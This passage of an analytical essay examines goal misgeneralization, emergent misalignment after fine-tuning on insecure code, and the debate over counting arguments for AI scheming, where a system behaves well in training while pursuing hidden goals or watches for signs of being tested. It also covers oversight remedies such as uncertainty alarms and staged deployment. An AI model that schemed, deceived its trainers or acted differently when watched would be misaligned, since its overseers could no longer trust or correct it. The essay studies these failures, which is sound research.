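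Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on the definition. The account of Shah and colleagues fits well for the models that still reason correctly, because they remain capable but their behaviour serves a goal other than the intended one. The agent-versus-device test might give a different result, since a fixed rule can describe a system that always answers A.

A second experiment shows how a reward can make a model worse at a task it could already do. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught a small Gemma model to imitate two characters. Every question was labeled A or B. "Alice" answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, and "Bob" did the opposite. The model learned to act as each character about half the time.

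The researchers then rewarded correct answers only on questions with label A. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B, although the questions behind the two labels were identical. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The experiment shows that correct rewards can select a behaviour that is already in a model, along with whatever that behaviour does on inputs without rewards. Because Barzdukas and colleagues planted this failure, it does not show that ordinary models contain such characters.

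### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts a result that seems related, which Betley and colleagues reported the same year. They fine-tuned language models on answers that contained insecure code. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the data presented as educational.

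Later studies found this "emergent misalignment" after training on other flawed material. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), other groups reproduced the effect with bad medical advice and with examples of exploiting faulty rewards.

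These are not clear cases of goal misgeneralization as defined above, because the definitions require correct feedback and the training answers here were examples of bad behaviour. A model that writes insecure code after such training has learned what it was taught. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists emergent misalignment and goal misgeneralization as different kinds of unintended generalization.

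Shah and colleagues had a similar difficulty with InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Its training may have included few harmful requests, so that it learned to be informative in all cases. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such advice. Because the fault may lie in this feedback, Shah and colleagues list the model only as a possible example.

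Still, the spread from code to general conversation resembles goal misgeneralization. The insecure examples fit both a model that writes bad code only when someone asks for code and a model that is harmful in general, so they do not determine which one training will produce. The educational version supports this reading, because the code was still insecure but the model did not become harmful elsewhere. What the model learned must therefore have depended on the context of the code as well as the code itself.

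*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* describes several attempts to explain why training produces the broad change. Some researchers found features inside the models that correspond to a persona and help cause the change. Others report that the broad change is the easier solution for a model to learn, which would be an inductive bias like an agent's tendency to learn "move right" before "find the coin".

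Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the amount of misbehaviour after narrow training varies between test questions. The models' internal responses to a question before this training partly predicted how badly they would answer it afterwards. The training also shifted their internal responses to training and test questions in moderately to highly similar directions, which suggests that the narrow examples changed something the models use for many kinds of questions.

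*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* attributes to Minder and colleagues the sceptical view that training on only narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and that experimenters should mix in ordinary examples. The paper also cites a result that is harder to explain by bad answers in the training data: Betley and colleagues found that training models on harmless material, such as outdated names for birds, also unexpectedly changed the identity the models seemed to adopt.

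## Arguments from the theorem to wrong goals, and how far they hold

The CoinRun agent and the parabola network went wrong in similar ways. Each matched its training data, and many continuations beyond the data were possible, of which training produced a wrong one. The similarity suggests an argument that starts from universal approximation and ends with wrong goals:

1. Large enough networks can approximate any continuous policy on a compact set of observations.
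2. The same class of networks therefore contains a policy that pursues the intended goal everywhere, and others that match it on the training support but pursue something else outside it.
3. Training feedback depends only on behaviour on the training support, so it cannot separate these policies.
4. Of all the policies that fit the training data, far more are wrong outside it than right.
5. Training will therefore probably produce a system with the wrong goal.

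The first three steps hold with small corrections. The fourth is true as a claim about the number of functions, but the conclusion also requires an assumption about which functions training tends to produce.

### "Go to the coin" and "go right"

An agent's network assigns a probability to each action. In CoinRun its input is an image, and the theorem applies because images of a given size form a compact set. An agent with memory responds to the sequence of images so far, and these sequences also form a compact set if episodes have limited length.

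Let $S$ be the set of images that can occur when the coin is next to the end wall, and let $T$ be the set of images that show a coin anywhere else. Both sets are finite, so they are compact, and they do not overlap. The policies "go to the coin" and "go right" choose the same actions on $S$ but can differ on $T$. For example, if the coin is on a ledge behind the agent, the agent turns back under the first policy and keeps running right under the second. The two-set construction then gives one network within $\varepsilon$ of "go to the coin" on both sets, and another within $\varepsilon$ of "go to the coin" on $S$ but within $\varepsilon$ of "go right" on $T$.

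These networks earn nearly the same average reward in training when $\varepsilon$ is small. On $S$, their probabilities for any action differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. If both face the same random events, with $a$ possible actions and at most $H$ steps per episode, the chance that they ever act differently during a training episode is at most $aH\varepsilon$. The reward is at most 10, so their average rewards differ by at most $10aH\varepsilon$. With 15 actions, 1,000 steps and an $\varepsilon$ of one ten-millionth, the difference is at most 0.015.

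The theorem guarantees only that some large enough network can represent each policy, while the networks in the experiments had a fixed size. The experiments show that these networks could represent both policies. Langosco and colleagues obtained agents that ran right when the coin never moved during training, and agents that went for the coin when it moved in some training levels. The 2024 AI Optimists essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, describes a similar demonstration for classifiers. Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded mistakes on held-out examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. In one case, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, although many nearby parameter settings fitted the training data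 equally well and scored below 53%, where guessing would score 50%. These classifiers could therefore represent bad solutions, but ordinary training avoided them.

### What the construction leaves open

The same proof shows that some network stands still on $T$ and another always finds the coin there, so it cannot show that training produces the wrong policy.

The theorem also cannot explain why the agents remained competent. Most functions on $T$ would make an agent move erratically or walk into enemies, yet the trained agents jumped over obstacles in levels they had never seen, so much of what they had learned carried over. Moving the coin left the obstacles and enemies much as they had been in training. The training data therefore still constrained how the agents responded to an approaching enemy, but not how they responded to a coin in a new place.

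Linear growth does not describe the CoinRun failure either, because moving a coin does not scale an image up. The images with a moved coin lie inside the compact set but outside the training support, like $x = 6$ in the parabola example with $K$ from −10 to 10. On the straight line in pixel space between an image with the coin at the end and one with it in the middle, the images show two faint coins, which never happens in the game. Drift towards a constant comes closer to describing the failure. Moving right is presumably the most common action in training, so an agent whose output had drifted towards its average would also tend to go right, but it would not time its jumps as the CoinRun agent does.

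### Inductive bias as the missing premise

Many policies are possible, so an argument that training will produce a wrong one needs a premise about which solutions training favours. One candidate is that training favours simple solutions and that proxies are often simpler than goals. For example, an agent can move right without recognizing a coin, but to seek the coin it has to detect a few pixels and reverse direction in response to them.

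*Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, a forum essay on learning theory, describes spectral bias, a tendency that fits this account. Networks with ReLU activations efficiently represent functions that change slowly with the input, but they struggle to learn rapid oscillations. "Go right" changes less from image to image than "go to the coin" does. However, the essay also cites Hong and colleagues, who removed the bias by changing the activation function, so not all neural networks have it.

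An agent may also encounter a proxy more often than the goal, as Langosco and colleagues suggested for the keys. In every successful CoinRun episode, the agent moves right many times but touches a coin only once.

Both explanations fit the known cases, but neither reliably predicts new ones. In the maze experiments, the preference between colour and shape varied with the random seed and between studies, and it is hard to think of a single measure of simplicity that would have predicted this. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on whether AI systems will deceive their trainers, finds discussions of simplicity "problematically vague" about what they mean by it and how gradient descent is supposed to select for it. One definition is the length of the code needed to write the network's algorithm. By that measure, "go right" is simpler than going to the coin for a network that starts from nothing,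 but the difference may be small for one that already has a coin detector.

### Alignment as curve fitting

People on AI safety forums often argue about alignment as if it were curve fitting, without considering inductive bias. A regression line, like the parabola network, can fit every point in one range and be badly wrong in the next. Someone who measures how far a spring stretches can justify the straight line by Hooke's law, but the law comes from outside those measurements and fails once the spring is stretched too far. On this view, any expectation that a trained system will behave well in new situations rests on an assumption that cannot be justified from the training data.

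That much is correct, and it is the problem of induction, which applies equally to all the predictions that turn out right. The argument doesn't establish how likely a wrong goal is, or why a system with one would stay competent.

A shorter version of the argument, that networks can approximate any algorithm and developers have no control over which one training finds, overstates both points. The theorem doesn't cover every algorithm, though this makes little practical difference for a machine with limited inputs. Developers also have some control, since moving the coin in 2% of the levels was enough to change which policy training found.

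*Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* makes a more basic objection to reasoning from universality. The theorem does not distinguish neural networks from polynomials or lookup tables, so it cannot explain what is special about networks. Any real network can also represent only a tiny fraction of the possible functions. Specifying an arbitrary yes-or-no answer for every black-and-white image of 784 pixels takes $2^{784}$ bits, or about $10^{236}$, while a network with 100 million parameters of 32 bits each holds 3.2 billion bits. The functions that people want networks to learn must therefore have a lot of structure. The essay emphasizes functions that can be built step by step from smaller ones, which suit deep networks.

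### The dispute over counting arguments

The claim that wrong policies outnumber right ones has received most attention in the debate about scheming. A schemer is a system that behaves well in training as a means to some other goal, which it pursues later. Carlsmith's report sets out a counting argument for expecting schemers. A system that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them give it a reason to behave well during training. In this sense there are more possible schemers, so other things equal, training should produce one. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, which says that if there are many ways to end up with a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training counts against it.

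Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. A network that generalizes must do something specific on new inputs, while one that merely memorizes its training data can do almost anything there. So there are more memorizers, and training should produce one. They test this on an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are $10^8$ possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. After 992 training examples, the number of functions that fit them all is

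$$19{,}999^{\,10^8 - 992}.$$

A function picked at random from these would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of answering each new problem correctly, but the trained networks did generalize. Larger networks can represent even more bad functions, yet they usually generalize better.

In their view, the mistake is relying on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favour one. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint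 at random from the whole disc. In the same way, a count over "possible goals" depends on how one describes goals, and gradient descent need not produce the goals in that description with equal probability.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained system has a separate component that could hold any goal. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would pick one that fools the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever instead of operating. It would not blackmail the administrators, because the classifier never learned to give such plans extreme scores. An objective inside a system can therefore be a poor guide to its behavior. They estimate the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. *Many arguments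 for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) likewise holds that the counting argument provides about zero evidence.

Steven Byrnes objects, in a comment on their essay, that a proper count does not predict memorization. It should count programs, or settings of a network's parameters, many of which compute the same function. Among programs of 1,000 bits, a rule that needs 100 bits leaves 900 free, so about $2^{900}$ programs implement it. Storing the training answers in a table of 600 bits leaves only 400 free, which gives about $2^{400}$ programs. Far more programs therefore generalize than memorize, even though more functions memorize. This defeats the parody, but a counting argument about goals may still hold. Suppose a program contains a capable planner and a place where its goal is written. There are many more ways to write some other goal there than to write "helpfulness". If the planner understands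 that it is in training, good behaviour serves every one of these goals, so the training data rule out none of them.

This reply works only if the system already plans ahead and knows about its training. Byrnes says that such scheming is far beyond the CoinRun agents, and that counting arguments provide negligible evidence without it. The two sides therefore disagree less about ordinary goal misgeneralization than their conclusions suggest. Another commenter points out that astronomically many strange policies also fit a training set in which the coin sometimes moves, but the agents still learned to go for the coin.

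One commenter on the 2026 post defends counting differently, arguing that friendly goals occupy a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of goals unless one builds in specific information to favour them. The post's author replies that, among all possible DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, but evolution produces legs quite easily. A selection process can therefore make an outcome likely even if that outcome occupies a tiny share of the space. The author still grants that counting provides some evidence, which is more than Belrose and Pope allow.

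A count that weights each solution by how likely training is to reach it would be sound, but its conclusion would depend entirely on the weights, which nobody can yet calculate for questions about goals. Belrose and Pope go too far in the other direction when they call deep learning "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want" on the grounds that it would otherwise have no economic value. Developers choose tasks on which networks do well and change the data when networks do badly, so useful systems are a selected sample. Deep learning also produced the CoinRun agents that ignored the coin.

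### Yao's claim that no universal approximator is safe

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the theorem, that any universal approximator complex enough to be useful has catastrophic failures almost everywhere in its input space, so perfect alignment is mathematically impossible. In the paper, an input is safe for given $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if no change of size $\delta$ to it changes the output by more than about $\varepsilon$.

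The main proof has three premises. The first is that almost every smooth function is full of unstable points. The second is that real tasks are unstable too, because every kind of network has adversarial examples, which are inputs with a tiny change that makes a network answer wrongly. The third is that universal approximators can approximate such unstable functions. Yao concludes that every useful network must have dense failures.

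The first premise is nearly the opposite of the theorem by Hassler Whitney that it cites. The theorem shows that the singular points of typical smooth maps from the plane to the plane form curves, which have no area. The second premise confuses the network with the target function. When an imperceptible change to a picture of a panda makes a classifier call it a gibbon, the correct answer is still "panda". The example therefore shows that the network departs from the target function, not that the target function is unstable.

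The third premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow, because a class of networks that can represent unstable functions can also represent stable ones. Suppose a continuous policy is safe and useful on a compact set of inputs. For any positive tolerance, the universal approximation theorem guarantees that some network stays within that tolerance of the policy at every input in the set. So if the theorem bears on whether safe networks exist, it supports their existence.

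Yao counts points near the boundaries between a ReLU network's linear pieces as catastrophic. The parabola network with 600 pieces has a breakpoint every 0.01, so every input between −3 and 3 is within 0.005 of a boundary or an end of the interval. By this standard nearly the whole interval is catastrophic, yet the network's error there is at most 0.000025. At each breakpoint the output is continuous and the slope changes by only 0.02.

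The paper's numerical bounds also wrongly imply that the safe region shrinks as $\delta$ shrinks, even though a smaller disturbance is easier to withstand. In a worked example, the largest safe complexity is about 0.000028 parameters. A one-parameter network that always outputs its parameter's value is perfectly stable, but it exceeds this limit by a factor of about 35,000. The paper gives only proof sketches for several of its central theorems. Another part of the argument relies on the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a network's output is to its parameters but does not determine how sensitive the output is to the network's inputs.

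Yao concedes that networks are useful in practice and says that an ordinary input is unlikely to trigger a failure, which is hard to reconcile with a failure density close to 1. The argument still supports a weaker point, already clear from the two-set construction, that good behaviour on tested inputs guarantees nothing about behaviour on untested ones.

### The opposite use of the theorem

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, use the theorem's limits to argue that machines will never have general intelligence. They are answering the argument that intelligent behaviour is a function, that networks can approximate any function, and that a large enough network could therefore be intelligent. They name three restrictions. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right parameters. It applies to fixed functions on compact domains, while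 living systems face open and shifting ones. And it assumes that the target is a stable mapping from inputs to outputs.

The restriction about training is correct, and it defeats the simple argument it was raised against. The restriction about compact domains is a weaker objection than suggested, because even in an open world, a robot with limited senses and a finite working life can have a compact set of possible inputs. The inputs it actually receives shift within that set, which is a problem about the training support.

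They base their doubt about a stable target on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average along one long history equals the average over all possible histories. They borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% per round, but a typical player's wealth falls by about 5%. If everyone starts with 100, after 100 rounds the average is about 13,000 and the typical player has about 0.5. The process is not ergodic, so past averages are misleading.

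Yet the rule of this gamble never changes. New wealth is either 1.5 or 0.6 times old wealth, and a network could learn these two straight lines. So a process can be non-ergodic and still follow a stable mapping. Landgrebe and Smith say the example is too simple to represent real complex systems, but then they need a separate argument that those systems have no learnable regularity. They show that low training error doesn't guarantee good performance when the distribution changes, but infer from this the much stronger claim that reliable performance is impossible. Networks sometimes extrapolate well, as they did on linear targets and on larger maps.

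They also hold that human brains respond adequately to such processes without preparation. So some physical system with limited senses can do it, and their case depends on the claim that nobody could obtain an adequate model of such a system. The approximation theorem does not address that claim. They acknowledge that flaws in current benchmarks do not prove their thesis either.

Yao infers failure from what networks can represent, while Landgrebe and Smith infer it from what the theorem does not guarantee. Neither inference is enough to determine which function a given training run will produce.

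### Widening the training support

If wrong goals arise where the training data don't determine behaviour, the direct remedy is to collect data there. This worked in CoinRun because the researchers knew that the coin's position mattered. Before a failure, a designer may not know which of the many features that stay constant in training should be varied. With 20 features that can each take two values, there are about a million combinations. Training rarely needs all of them. In one study, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of a level was enough. But the designer has no way to know in advance which combinations will be enough.

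Testing has a similar limit. If a system passes all of 3,000 independent trials, one can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.1% of cases from the same source, but this bound doesn't apply to cases that the source never produces.

Designers cannot sample some situations before deployment. They can simulate a system's first day in control of a real power grid, but the simulation will differ from the real grid in some ways. If $S$ contains everything that happens in simulation and $T$ everything on the real grid, the two-set construction gives a network that behaves well on $S$ and arbitrarily on $T$. For most systems this is only a possibility, and similarity between the two settings makes good behaviour more likely. It would be a serious concern for a system that had learned to look for signs of being tested. Belrose and Pope consider such a system unlikely, partly because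 its behaviour would have to change abruptly in response to subtle cues.

### Building in structure

Designers can also choose a class of networks that excludes wrong policies. Building a minimum operation into graph networks helped them find shortest paths because people knew the form of the solution. People seldom have a similar formula for goals, and even a helpful structure may not resolve the ambiguity.

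Suppose a CoinRun agent received the coin's position relative to itself as an extra input. In training the coin would nearly always be ahead, so "go right" would still fit the training data. A designer could also build the network so that a mirrored image always produces the mirrored action. This rules out "go right", because in a mirrored level the agent would have to go left. It doesn't rule out "go to the end wall", since the wall is next to the coin in both versions, and the critic in the original experiment had learned to value the wall. Each constraint of this kind removes the proxies that the designer thought of, and perhaps some others.

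### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A third approach lets the system stop or ask a person when an input is unlike its training data, but it is hard to decide what counts as unlike. Moving the coin changes only a few pixels but reverses the correct action, while a new background changes thousands of pixels and should make no difference. A detector that measures distance between images would flag the new background and miss the moved coin, and one that responds only to changes relevant to the goal would need a representation of the goal.

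Shah and colleagues propose asking a person when several trained functions disagree, which works only if the functions have learned different proxies. Their own ten CoinRun agents all seem to have ignored the coin, so the agents would probably have agreed on where to go.

An alarm also has drawbacks. At a million decisions a day, a false alarm rate of 1% means 10,000 questions a day for the people in charge, who would have to raise the threshold or stop reading carefully. Pausing may also be unsafe, for example for a vehicle on a motorway.

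If nobody can sample certain situations in advance, developers can deploy a system in stages and correct it as those situations arise. This works only if someone notices the early failures and the damage is reversible. For example, the agent in the tree-chopping world learned to leave some trees standing only after it had cut down almost all of them.
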